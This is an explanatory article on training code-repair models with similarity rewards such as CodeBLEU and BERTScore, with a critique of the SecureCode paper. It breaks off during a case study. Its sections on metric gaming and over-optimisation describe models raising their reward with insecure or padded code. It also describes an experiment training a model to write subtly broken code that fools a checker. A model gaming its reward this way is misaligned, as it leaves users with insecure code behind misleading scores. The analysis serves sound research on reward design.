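# Training code models with similarity rewards: when the score rises and security does not

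## What a similarity reward is and why it is used

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers who train models to write or repair code use a similarity reward, a score that is higher the more closely the model's code matches code that a human wrote for the same task. A short program computes the score by comparing the two texts, which takes far less work than building real software and attacking it. But the comparison never runs the code, so the reward can rise whether the model has learned to write secure code or only code that looks secure.

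Take this function in the C programming language, which stores a value at position `i` of a list with `count` entries:

```c
void set_price(int *prices, int count, int i, int value) {
    prices[i] = value;
}
```

Nothing stops `i` from being negative or larger than the list allows, and C does not check. Someone who controls `i` can therefore overwrite memory that belongs to other parts of the program. A flaw that an attacker can use in this way, to make a program do what it should not, is a vulnerability. One line above the assignment removes it:

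```c
    if (i < 0 || i >= count) return;
```

A similarity reward measures how close the model's output is to the reference patch, which is the human-written fix (here, the function with its new bounds check). Real fixes can be just as small. *SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a C function for displaying network addresses that was fixed by adding one line, which returns early if a length is negative.

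### Why developers do not simply run the code

The direct way to judge a repair is to compile the program with the model's code in place, feed it the input that used to trigger the flaw, and check that the program still does its job. With old vulnerabilities, the program often does not compile. In *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild past vulnerable versions of open-source programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous automated bug-finding service. With existing methods, 63% of them did not build, mostly because the libraries and build tools they depend on had changed or disappeared. Big-Vul, PrimeVul and CVEFixes, three large collections of vulnerable code from real projects, come without build environments or triggering inputs. Even with human effort, 32 of the 150 vulnerabilities sampled in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) could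 not be reproduced, 22 of them because the participants could not set up the software environment.

These gaps are the usual argument for scoring by similarity. Yang and colleagues rely on this argument for vulnerability repair. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to fix ordinary software issues and rewards text similarity for the same reason, and also because of the resources needed to execute code.

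The argument that nobody can run the vulnerabilities is still fair for the older datasets, but it has become a poor description of vulnerabilities in general. Mei and colleagues rebuilt and re-triggered 81% of the vulnerabilities they attempted, 6,138 in all, though their collection covers only memory errors in C and C++ that crash the program. Language-model agents now reproduce other kinds of flaw too. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) reports that a system called CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 recent CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). *FORGE* (2026) puts that system's cost at $2.77 per CVE. Agents in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reproduced 56 of 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities for about $4 a case, and the average cost in *NICE* (2026) was $0.73.

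The remaining difficulty is repetition. An agent has to rebuild a vulnerable program only once, but a training run has to score every output. Wei and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 32 problems at each of 1,600 training steps, or about 819,000 outputs to score. Comparing that many pairs of texts is trivial, but compiling and attacking that many copies of a large program takes substantial computation.

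In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) base their advice on these conditions. They class similarity as a "reference-based proxy", a stand-in for correctness. Where tests are available and take few resources to run, they recommend test results as the main reward, with similarity at most as an extra signal when almost every output fails. Where execution is unavailable, as they find it often is in vulnerability repair, they recommend similarity but warn against treating it as evidence of correctness. They also warn against combining test results and similarity in a weighted sum, because high similarity can then make up for a failed test.

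They also advise developers to verify that the proxy tracks real success. This advice is harder to follow, because developers can't do that check on code they can't run. They can partly work around this by training on the large collections of code that doesn't run and checking the resulting model on a smaller collection that does, such as ARVO.

### Three ways to score resemblance

Edit similarity is the simplest score:

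$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here M is the number of matched tokens (the words, numbers and symbols of the code) and T is the total number of tokens in both texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0. Wei and colleagues use Python's *difflib* library. According to its documentation, the algorithm finds the longest unbroken run that both sequences contain, then repeats the search to the left and right of that run. The result can depend on which text comes first. For example, comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, but comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5.

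In the example above, the vulnerable function has 25 tokens and the patched one has 37. All 25 match tokens in the patched function, so a model that returns the vulnerable code unchanged scores 50/62, or about 0.81. This score is the copy baseline, which is needed to interpret a repair model's score.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, build on BLEU, a score from machine translation, and combine four parts:

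$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

- BLEU measures what share of the output's word sequences, usually one to four tokens long, also occur in the reference. It averages these shares geometrically and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference.
- BLEU_weight does the same for single tokens, but a keyword of the programming language, such as `int` or `return`, counts five times as much as any other token.
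- Match_ast turns both programs into syntax trees, ignores the names in them, and computes the share of the reference's subtrees that also appear in the output.
- Match_df computes the same share for data-flow links, which record where the value of each variable comes from.

The last part is meant to catch errors of logic that the others miss. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that should return `y` but returns `x`. It has a BLEU score of 95 out of 100 and a perfect syntax match, and only its data flow differs. Their worked examples weight all four parts at 0.25, but they recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which base most of the score on structure.

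The CodeBLEU paper argues that the metric agrees with human judgement. Ten programmers rated outputs on three tasks, and the correlation between CodeBLEU and the ratings was at least 0.97 on each. Each coefficient compares only three or four systems, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. On bug fixing, the task closest to vulnerability repair, the share of exact matches correlated with the ratings even more closely than CodeBLEU did. CodeBLEU ranked the bug-fixing systems in the right order, but a high score did not mean a good fix. The weakest system scored 81 out of 100, while the programmers rated it 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The programmers rated general quality, and the study did not test security separately.

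BERTScore drops exact matching altogether. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use a neural language model to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. Let s(i, j) be the similarity between token i of the reference and token j of the output, measured as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For a reference of m tokens and an output of n tokens, they define recall R, precision P and the combined score F:

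$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\, s(i,j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\, s(i,j) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Recall matches each reference token with the most similar token in the output and averages the similarities. Precision does the same for each output token, matching it with a reference token. Several tokens can match the same one. A missing bounds check therefore lowers recall only to the extent that its tokens have no close matches elsewhere in the function, and most functions contain some other `if` or `return`. Zhang and colleagues tested the score on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it agreed with human judges better than earlier scores did. Those results are for natural language and do not by themselves show that the score works for code.

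### How a model learns from the score

The training loop is the same for all three scores. The model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, receives a vulnerable function and samples several candidate repairs. The scorer compares each candidate with the reference patch. A weight update then makes the candidates with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable, and the loop repeats with the next function. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference token by token, whereas reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts and gives partial credit for a near match.

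Wei and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of G candidates with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of candidate i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four candidates score 0.80, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.90, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation about 0.036, so the advantages are −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, estimates the baseline with a second neural network trained alongside the policy, which takes additional memory and computation.

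Under this formula, text that every candidate copies from the input raises all scores alike and cancels out, so a high copy baseline does not in itself prevent learning. But the division magnifies small differences. Scores of 0.845, 0.849, 0.851 and 0.855 would give the same four advantages as before, even if the whole gap came from the choice of variable names. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the model learns almost nothing from a group whose scores are all equal, however many of the candidates are wrong. If all candidates are still vulnerable but their scores differ, the update favours the one that looks most like the patch.

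The full objective, in the form that Wei and colleagues use, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

The ratio ρ compares the probability of a candidate under the updated policy with its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term, the KL penalty, uses KL divergence to measure how far the trained policy π_θ has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model at the start of training, and β sets the penalty's weight. Shao and colleagues describe such a penalty as the standard defence against over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. They set β to 0.04. *Geometric-Mean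 Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

The penalty limits how far the model moves from the starting model, whether or not the change improves security. If the starting model tends to omit bounds checks, the penalty also discourages it from changing that.

### How the score and security can part

A similarity reward can fail security in three different ways, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

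Even before training, the score may not distinguish secure code from insecure code. Suppose a model writes `i > count` where the reference patch has `i >= count`. Only one token differs, but an attacker can now write one entry past the end of the list. If the scorer rates near misses like this about as highly as working repairs, training does little to make the model produce working repairs. Researchers can test for this problem without training a model by scoring secure and insecure versions of the same functions and checking whether the secure ones score higher. Masud and colleagues recommend a check of this type, asking authors to report the rank correlation between a proxy and a trusted test.

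Over-optimisation differs in that the reward works at first. Human patches contain checks, and a model that imitates them may learn to add them too. Once the easy gains are gone, the score may rise because the model matches details of naming and layout more closely, while security falls. To detect this, researchers have to save the model at many points during training and test the security of each saved version in a way that does not depend on resemblance, such as replaying an exploit. Comparing only the first and last versions can hide the fall, because if security rises and then loses half of its gain, the last version is still more secure than the first.

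In metric gaming, a model raises its score by exploiting how the score is computed instead of doing the task. Ren and colleagues note that BLEU penalises short outputs because a translation system could otherwise raise its score by shortening its output without improving the translation. CodeBLEU's syntax and data-flow parts, which make up 80% of the score under the recommended weights, divide by the number of items in the reference, so superfluous code never lowers them. A model could include everything in the reference, add unsafe code, and lose only a modest amount from the other 20%. Gaming can also cause the late fall in security that marks over-optimisation, so a curve of security over training cannot show which one occurred. Evidence of gaming has to come from reading the outputs or rescoring them with a different measure to see whether the gain remains.

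## How similarity scores rate insecure code

Many security fixes change only a few lines of a function. The vulnerable function therefore already resembles its reference patch and receives most of the maximum similarity score without any edits.

### A worked example

Suppose a reference patch has 40 tokens, 8 of which form the security check. The vulnerable function is the same code without the check, so all 32 of its tokens match. If a model returns that function unchanged, its output has an edit similarity of 2 × 32 / 72, or 0.89. Another candidate, which removes the flaw by restructuring the function, has 38 tokens and shares only 20 with the reference, so it scores 2 × 20 / 78, or 0.51.

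Suppose GRPO compares four candidates for this function: two unchanged copies, a near-copy that changes one token but keeps the flaw (scoring 2 × 31 / 72, or 0.86), and the secure rewrite. The four scores have a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

| Candidate | Secure? | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | No | 0.89 | +0.64 |
| Unchanged copy | No | 0.89 | +0.64 |
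| Near-copy | No | 0.86 | +0.45 |
| Rewrite | Yes | 0.51 | −1.73 |

The update makes all three insecure candidates more probable and the only secure one much less probable. Text that every candidate copied would not affect the advantages, but the secure candidate is a rewrite that does not copy the text the others share, so it gets a lower similarity score.

Subtracting the copy baseline from every score would not help, because shifting or rescaling all four scores together leaves the advantages as they were.

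The result depends on what the model samples. If one of the two copies were instead identical to the reference patch, it would score 1.00 and get the largest advantage, about +1.01. The remaining copy would still get +0.41, and the rewrite would get −1.66. A similarity reward is therefore most useful on functions where the model already sometimes produces something close to the human fix.

### Scoring the whole function or only the patch

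One remedy is to compare only the lines that changed. The effect is easy to see on the function `set_price`, which needs the 12-token line `if (i < 0 || i >= count) return;` before it writes to the list. A programmer could fix it equally well by replacing the assignment with this line:

```c
    if (i >= 0 && i < count) prices[i] = value;
```

The table below gives the edit similarity of five versions to the reference patch, first for the whole function and then for the added lines alone.

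| Version | Secure? | Whole function | Added lines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patch | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct check, worded differently | Yes | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Check with `>` instead of `>=` | No | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Correct check placed after the assignment | No | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Unchanged vulnerable function | No | 0.81 | 0 |

Patch-level scoring gives no credit for leaving the code unchanged. It also makes small changes to long functions visible in the score, because the unchanged text no longer counts.

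Comparing only the changed line does not solve the problem of near misses. The check with the wrong operator is still exploitable, but it matches 11 of 12 tokens and scores 2 × 11 / 24, or 0.92. The differently worded fix drops to 0.48 even though it is safe. A check placed after the assignment comes too late to prevent anything, yet it gets a perfect score because its text is identical to the reference line. Including the neighbouring lines would lower that last score but would also restore some credit for unchanged text. Neither column puts both secure versions above all three insecure ones.

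### How similar real vulnerable and fixed functions are

PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities, contains many pairs like these. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) matched 5,480 of its 6,968 vulnerable functions (79%) with their patched versions. They kept only pairs that share at least 80% of their text, which excludes larger rewrites. For those functions, an unchanged copy of the vulnerable code would have an edit similarity of roughly 0.8 or more to the patched version.

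Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, measured similarity on 3,789 PrimeVul pairs. They parsed each function into a syntax tree and computed the share of nodes the two versions have in common, ignoring order and nesting. The mean was 0.94 and the median 0.97. When they instead counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, the mean similarity was only 0.27. They attribute this low figure to the method, which counts a modified subtree as if it had been replaced in bulk. In one pair, a change of about 10 nodes counted as 60 edits.

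Neural embeddings separate the vulnerable and fixed versions even less. Farhad and Dass averaged the token embeddings of each function into a single vector. The mean cosine similarity between versions was 0.9988 with CodeBERT, a language model for code, and 0.9767 with UniXcoder, the lowest of the five models they tried. A typical security fix therefore moves a whole-function embedding very little. These figures are not BERTScores, because BERTScore matches tokens one by one instead of averaging them first.

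Training such a model to recognise vulnerabilities did not help much. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on PrimeVul's labels and tested it on unseen pairs of functions. It labelled both functions correctly in 1.77% of the pairs and called both harmless in 86%. CodeBERT is a small, old model, but it is the basis of CodeBERTScore, a variant of BERTScore for code.

The reference code can be a poor guide to security. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier manual check in which only 25% of the sampled functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, and 52% in CVEFixes, were actually vulnerable. Commits that fix a vulnerability often change other functions too, and automatic labelling marks all of them as vulnerable. A model rewarded for reproducing those changes may learn edits unrelated to security. Ding and colleagues' own labelling methods reached 86% and 92% accuracy.

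Other flaws may remain after a genuine fix. Farhad and Dass ran three static analysers, programs that look for suspicious code without running it, on patched functions that remained especially close to the vulnerable version. About 61% of these functions drew a warning from at least one analyser. Some warnings will be false alarms, particularly because the researchers had to add stand-ins for missing parts of each program. Still, a similarity score of 1.00 means only that the model reproduced the reference, including any flaws in it.

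### What a copy scores on repair benchmarks

The same effect appears in ordinary bug fixing. In the code-refinement task of *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, a model must turn a buggy function into the fixed one. *Model-Agnostic Syntactical Information for Pre-Trained Programming Language Models* (2023) reports that returning the buggy function unchanged gets a higher BLEU score than the baseline models do. The paper therefore reports accuracy alongside BLEU and warns that either number alone can mislead.

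Copying does not win everywhere. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), the task is to revise code in response to a reviewer's comment, and trained models score well above a copy:

| Method | BLEU | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Return the input unchanged | 58.75 | 0% |
| T5 | 77.03 | 15.08% |
| CodeT5 | 80.82 | 24.41% |
| CodeReviewer | 82.61 | 30.32% |

These models clearly learned to make useful changes, but copying the code unchanged already scores 58.75 BLEU. CodeReviewer's score of 82.61 is 23.86 points higher, or 58% of the 41.25 points available above that baseline. BLEU also compresses the differences between the models. From T5 to CodeReviewer, it rises by less than 6 points, while the share of exact matches doubles.

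Small edits to code can change its meaning a great deal, so *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) advises using BLEU only to compare models with each other or with a baseline, such as one that never changes the code.

### Studies of scores against correctness

The case for similarity scores is that they agree with better measures on average, and several studies support it to some extent.

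Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable evidence in *CodeBERTScore*. They trained a separate version of CodeBERT for each programming language and used these models' embeddings in place of BERTScore's. They scored solutions that Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, had written for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests. The table shows Kendall's τ between each score and whether the solution passed. A τ of 1 means they always order a pair of solutions the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

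| Score | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

CodeBERTScore beats BLEU and CodeBLEU in all four languages, although METEOR, an older score from machine translation, does slightly better in Java and JavaScript. CodeBERTScore also agreed best with programmers' ratings of short Python snippets, with a τ of 0.517 against 0.350 for CodeBLEU. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reference function returns the position of an item in a list. BLEU gives the higher score to a candidate that returns only whether the item is present, because its text is closer to the reference, while CodeBERTScore gives the higher score to a correct candidate with a different loop.

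The correlations are weakest in C++ and JavaScript. Of the four languages, C++ is the closest to the C code in most vulnerability datasets. If there were no ties, its τ of 0.327 would mean that the score orders about two thirds of pairs correctly. CodeBERTScore also leaves punctuation, except for arithmetic operators, out of the final comparison. If it leaves out comparison operators such as `>=` too, a wrong one affects the score only through the embeddings of nearby tokens.

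*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) found a much weaker relation. Naik scored the outputs of ten models on 421 basic Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The correlation with passing the tests was 0.162 for CodeBERTScore and 0.103 for BERTScore. Plain edit similarity did slightly better, at 0.186. CodeBERTScore's correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether a solution passes. These numbers are not directly comparable with those from Zhou and colleagues, because Naik used different models and a different correlation coefficient.

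CodeBERTScore was much more closely related to edit similarity, with a τ of 0.72. This suggests the embeddings mostly measure how much of the text a programmer would have to change. A higher average score also did not always mean that a model solved more problems. On MBPP, CodeLLaMA-13B had an average CodeBERTScore of 0.755 and passed 2.7% of the problems, while CodeGemma-7B scored 0.749 and passed 49.4%.

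Naik also replaced the variable names in each output with generic ones. Renaming doesn't change what the program does, but it lowered the average CodeBERTScore from 0.879 to 0.847. The ranking of the outputs stayed largely the same, which Naik considers a strength of the score. When the score is used as a training reward, however, a difference of 0.03 caused by renaming can matter, because GRPO turns small differences within a group into large advantages.

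The scores and human judgement also disagree over small differences. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) compared six scores, including BLEU and CodeBLEU, with developers' ratings of how helpful each snippet was. Twelve developers rated the output of five models on short Python tasks, and four rated the output of two models that wrote classes for cards in the game Hearthstone. To get more comparisons than so few models allow, the researchers created synthetic models by replacing some of a model's outputs with better- or worse-rated ones.

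On the short Python tasks, none of the six scores could identify the better model with more than 95% certainty when the models were less than 5 points apart on a 100-point scale. On the Hearthstone classes, a gap of 2 points was enough, perhaps because the classes follow a rigid template. ChrF, which compares short runs of characters, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest shared subsequence, did best.

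These thresholds apply to averages over whole test sets. Evtikhiev and Sokolov did not judge the scores on single snippets because they had an average of 4.5 grades per snippet on the Python tasks, and earlier work had suggested that a stable rating needs about 15. A training reward is always applied to single snippets, so even the 5-point threshold does not apply to it.

In *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023), Liu, Bao and colleagues checked 100 outputs that ChatGPT had written from text descriptions and 100 that it had translated from C# to Java. Three of the researchers voted on whether each output did the same thing as the reference.

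| Task | CodeBLEU on the full test set | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | 50.18 | 31 of 100 |
| C# to Java | 48.80 | 59 of 100 |

The task with the slightly higher CodeBLEU had about half as many outputs equivalent to the reference. Liu and colleagues partly blame vague task descriptions, which left ChatGPT to guess what the reference did. This makes the two tasks harder to compare, but most of the text-to-code outputs still behaved differently from a reference they resembled fairly well.

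Liu and colleagues raised ChatGPT's CodeBLEU score on the text-to-code task from 28.05 to 50.18 by improving the prompts. Some of the new instructions told ChatGPT to leave out comments and use names such as `arg0` and `loc0`, as the reference code does. In a trial on 100 examples, adding these instructions alone raised CodeBLEU from 25.05 to 36.00. Other instructions listed the methods that the reference code calls. The researchers checked correctness only for the best prompts, so their data do not show how much of the rise reflects better code.

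*LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2026) applied five scores to the same models' fixes for vulnerable C functions. A fine-tuned version of DeepSeek R1 had a CodeBERTScore of 0.89 and a CodeBLEU score of 0.34. Different scales could explain that gap, but the two scores also ranked outputs differently. Llama 3.1 had a CodeBERTScore of 0.85 after fine-tuning and 0.65 when it only saw a few examples in its prompt. Its CodeBLEU score was lower after fine-tuning, at 0.19 compared with 0.37 with examples. A developer's choice between these scores as the reward would therefore determine which version of Llama 3.1 counted as better. Sultana and colleagues ran neither tests nor security checks, so their results don't show which score was right.

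### Why a positive average correlation is not enough

A correlation computed over many problems compares candidates for the same problem, but it also compares candidates for easy problems with candidates for hard ones. On an easy problem, most outputs are correct and also resemble the reference, so comparisons across problems can produce a positive correlation by themselves. GRPO compares each candidate only with others for the same input.

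Take two vulnerabilities with four candidate fixes each:

| | Secure fixes | Insecure fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy vulnerability | Three, each scoring 0.90 | One, scoring 0.95 |
| Hard vulnerability | One, scoring 0.50 | Three, each scoring 0.55 |

Across all eight candidates, the secure fixes have an average similarity score of 0.80 and the insecure ones 0.65. The correlation between score and security is about 0.40, well above what Naik measured for correctness. Yet for each vulnerability, the insecure fixes score higher than the secure ones. Every insecure fix has a positive advantage and every secure fix a negative one, so training on either vulnerability pushes the model toward insecure fixes.

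The numbers are invented, and real scores may well rank fixes for the same vulnerability better than this, but we can't tell from the published averages. Candidates for one repair are also much more alike than solutions written from scratch, because most of their text comes from the same input. Ranking them therefore depends on a few tokens, which is harder than telling a finished solution from an unrelated attempt.

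Code that passes its tests can still be insecure. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a program gives the expected output for a handful of inputs. The vulnerable `set_price` passes any test that uses a valid position and fails only when someone supplies one outside the list. A similarity score could therefore predict test results perfectly without predicting whether an attacker can exploit the code. To find out whether a particular reward is higher for secure code, researchers would need to run security checks on several candidate fixes for each vulnerability, preferably sampled from the model they intend to train.

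### Training a model to write wrong code that looks right

Students at Stanford University trained Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B to rewrite correct MBPP solutions as code that looks similar but fails the tests. They wanted realistic bugs for training other models. The reward was higher when the output failed the tests, when it stayed close to the original by edit similarity, and when a second model mistook it for correct code.

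After PPO training, the generator's failing outputs on the training problems averaged 95.12% edit similarity to the correct solutions. The generator produced a failing version for 89% of those problems and 83% of the test problems. It had up to five attempts at each, so these are not failure rates for single outputs.

Most of the generator's changes were tiny, such as commenting out lines, renaming variables or altering constants. In one example it replaced a closing square bracket with a parenthesis, which the Python interpreter would reject. Later in training, the generator collapsed and began to produce text that was not code, and the second model still rated some of it highly.

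The experiment shows that even a small model can learn to write code that is about 95% similar to a correct solution and still wrong. It does not show that a similarity reward alone would produce such code, because this generator was also rewarded for failing the tests. The tests measured ordinary correctness, so the broken programs were not necessarily vulnerable.

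## SecureCode: vulnerability repair rewarded by CodeBLEU and BERTScore

*Code Security Vulnerability Repair Using Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Islam, Karkevandi and Najafirad, 2024) was an early attempt to train a model to repair vulnerabilities using similarity alone as the reward. The system, called SecureCode in some places and CodeRepair in others, is a version of the code model CodeGen2 that takes a vulnerable C or C++ function and returns a repaired one. The researchers trained it with PPO, using the sum of CodeBLEU and BERTScore as the reward. They used no compiler, test or exploit in the reward or the evaluation.

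### The argument against supervised fine-tuning

Islam and colleagues start from the view that supervised fine-tuning can neglect the one or two lines that a security fix adds. In their example, a function copies data into an array, and the reference patch adds the line `dest[99] = NULL`. A model that omits this line still gets almost every token right, so its loss is low, and they argue that training does little to teach it the line.

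The loss they mean is cross-entropy. For a vulnerable function x and a reference patch of N tokens, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token after seeing the correct tokens before it.

The `set_price` patch provides a test of the argument. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the 25 tokens it can copy, 0.05 to the `if` that opens the bounds check, and 0.8 to each of the other 11 tokens in the check. The average loss is 0.15, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.86, so the model seems to have nearly mastered the task. But the 12 tokens in the check account for 96% of the loss. Tokens that the model predicts badly also have the largest effect on the weight update, so training concentrates on the check even though the average loss is low.

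The argument is stronger for code generation after training. Suppose the model has learned to start a check at the right place with a probability of 0.4. To match the reference, it must also produce the other 11 tokens. If each has a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole check is 0.4 × 0.8¹¹, or about 0.03. The probability of continuing with the original code is 0.6, so a search for the most probable output will return the vulnerable function unchanged, even though the model has learned a good deal about where checks belong.

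Reinforcement learning can correct this, because it moves probability toward whichever complete output scores highest. Whether that output is secure depends on the reward.

### What the reward compares

The reward is a plain sum:

$$R = R_{\text{CodeBLEU}} + R_{\text{BERTScore}}$$

Islam and colleagues do not give the weights of CodeBLEU's four parts. They also describe the comparisons in two incompatible ways. In their prose, CodeBLEU compares the model's new line with the new line in the reference patch, while BERTScore compares the whole output with the vulnerable input to check that the function still works as intended. In their definitions of the formulas, both scores compare the generated code with the reference patch.

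The two readings treat an unchanged copy of the vulnerable function very differently:

| Reading | Reward for an unchanged copy | Reward for the reference patch |
|---|---|---|
| Prose: new line against new line, output against input | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + slightly less than 1 |
| Formulas: output against reference patch for both scores | Both scores high, so close to 2 for a long function | 1 + 1 = 2 |

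If the formulas are right, the reward penalises leaving out the security line only slightly, the same weakness that Islam and colleagues find in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy at least penalises each missing token separately, whereas this reward gives a single number for the whole function.

The prose version largely avoids that problem, because a model that adds nothing loses the whole CodeBLEU term. The BERTScore term compares the output with the vulnerable function, so any change, including the fix, can only lower it. This term may discourage the model from deleting useful code, but it cannot favour a secure version over a vulnerable one. Only CodeBLEU on the added line pushes the model towards secure code, and it scores a check with the wrong comparison operator nearly as high as a correct one. A fix that only deletes lines has no added line to compare, and BERTScore penalises the deletion.

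Islam and colleagues call their BERTScore formula F1, but it averages only over the reference tokens, which makes it recall. Extra code in the output therefore barely lowers the score. If they trained with the formula as printed, the reward favours additions over deletions, whether the output is compared with the input or the reference.

They also print a loss that contains the term

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \hat{y})\big)$$

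where y is the reference patch, ŷ is the model's output and σ is an activation function. Developers normally use a loss of this form to train a reward model, a neural network that learns to score preferred outputs above others. CodeBLEU and BERTScore are fixed calculations with no such network to train, and Islam and colleagues do not explain how the loss and the sum fit together. Anyone trying to reproduce SecureCode would have to guess which reward produced the results.

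Later researchers have tried to direct the reward at the security-relevant code. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards for whole outputs are too coarse, so they reward individual tokens instead.

### Data and results

The training data came from VulDeeLocator, a dataset of C and C++ code with 40,382 vulnerable snippets and 115,157 others. The snippets come from the National Vulnerability Database and the Software Assurance Reference Dataset, two US government collections. Islam and colleagues randomly split the data into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which can leave near-copies of training functions in the test set.

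Training ran for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with a limit of 512 tokens. CodeGen2 processes the vulnerable function and its repair as one sequence. If the limit covers both, they can average at most about 255 tokens each.

SecureCode compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at three model sizes. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of tokens that the output and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

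| Model size | BLEU, supervised | BLEU, reinforcement learning | Rouge-L, supervised | Rouge-L, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 3.7B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU and Rouge-L at every model size, most for the smallest model. But BLEU is one of the four parts of CodeBLEU, so the models were graded partly on what they had been trained to maximise. Rouge-L is not in the reward, but it also measures overlap with the reference. The results are good evidence that training made the models' output more similar to the reference, but they don't include any measurement of security.

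Islam and colleagues did not report a copy baseline either. For a patch that inserts one 12-token line in the middle of a function, the BLEU score of an unchanged copy depends mainly on the function's length:

| Length of the patched function | BLEU of an unchanged copy |
|---|---|
| 37 tokens (`set_price`) | 0.58 |
| 100 tokens | 0.86 |
| 200 tokens | 0.93 |

With functions of about 100 tokens and fixes of this size, a program that always returned its input unchanged would match the best SecureCode model's score. The program's actual score depends on the test set and could be higher or lower. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the increase came from better repairs. The 1B model's rise from 0.50 to 0.70 could mean only that it learned to copy the rest of the function with fewer mistakes.

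Islam and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion of limitations, where they write that BLEU and Rouge-L only compare tokens and do not capture the security parts of a repair. They call for measures that do. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (2023), published three months before their paper, had already reported a security score, SEC@k, alongside CodeBLEU. In one comparison, SEC@2 improved by 89.30% and CodeBLEU@2 by 37.85%, so the size of the gain in one was a poor guide to the gain in the other.

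### The three case studies

The direct argument that SecureCode improves security relies on three functions from the evaluation data. Islam and colleagues discuss the models' repairs of these functions but do not report compiling, testing or attacking any of the repaired code. The assessments below come from analyzing the code as printed in the paper.

The first function comes from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. It loops over a set of sessions and locks each one while it updates it. A lock, or mutex, stops two threads from changing the same data at once. The reinforcement-learned model added the last statement in the loop:

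```cpp
for (auto it : graph->sessions) {
    {
        mutex_lock session_lock(it.first->mu);
        // ... update the session ...
    }
    mutex_unlock session_unlock(it.first->mu);   // added
}
```

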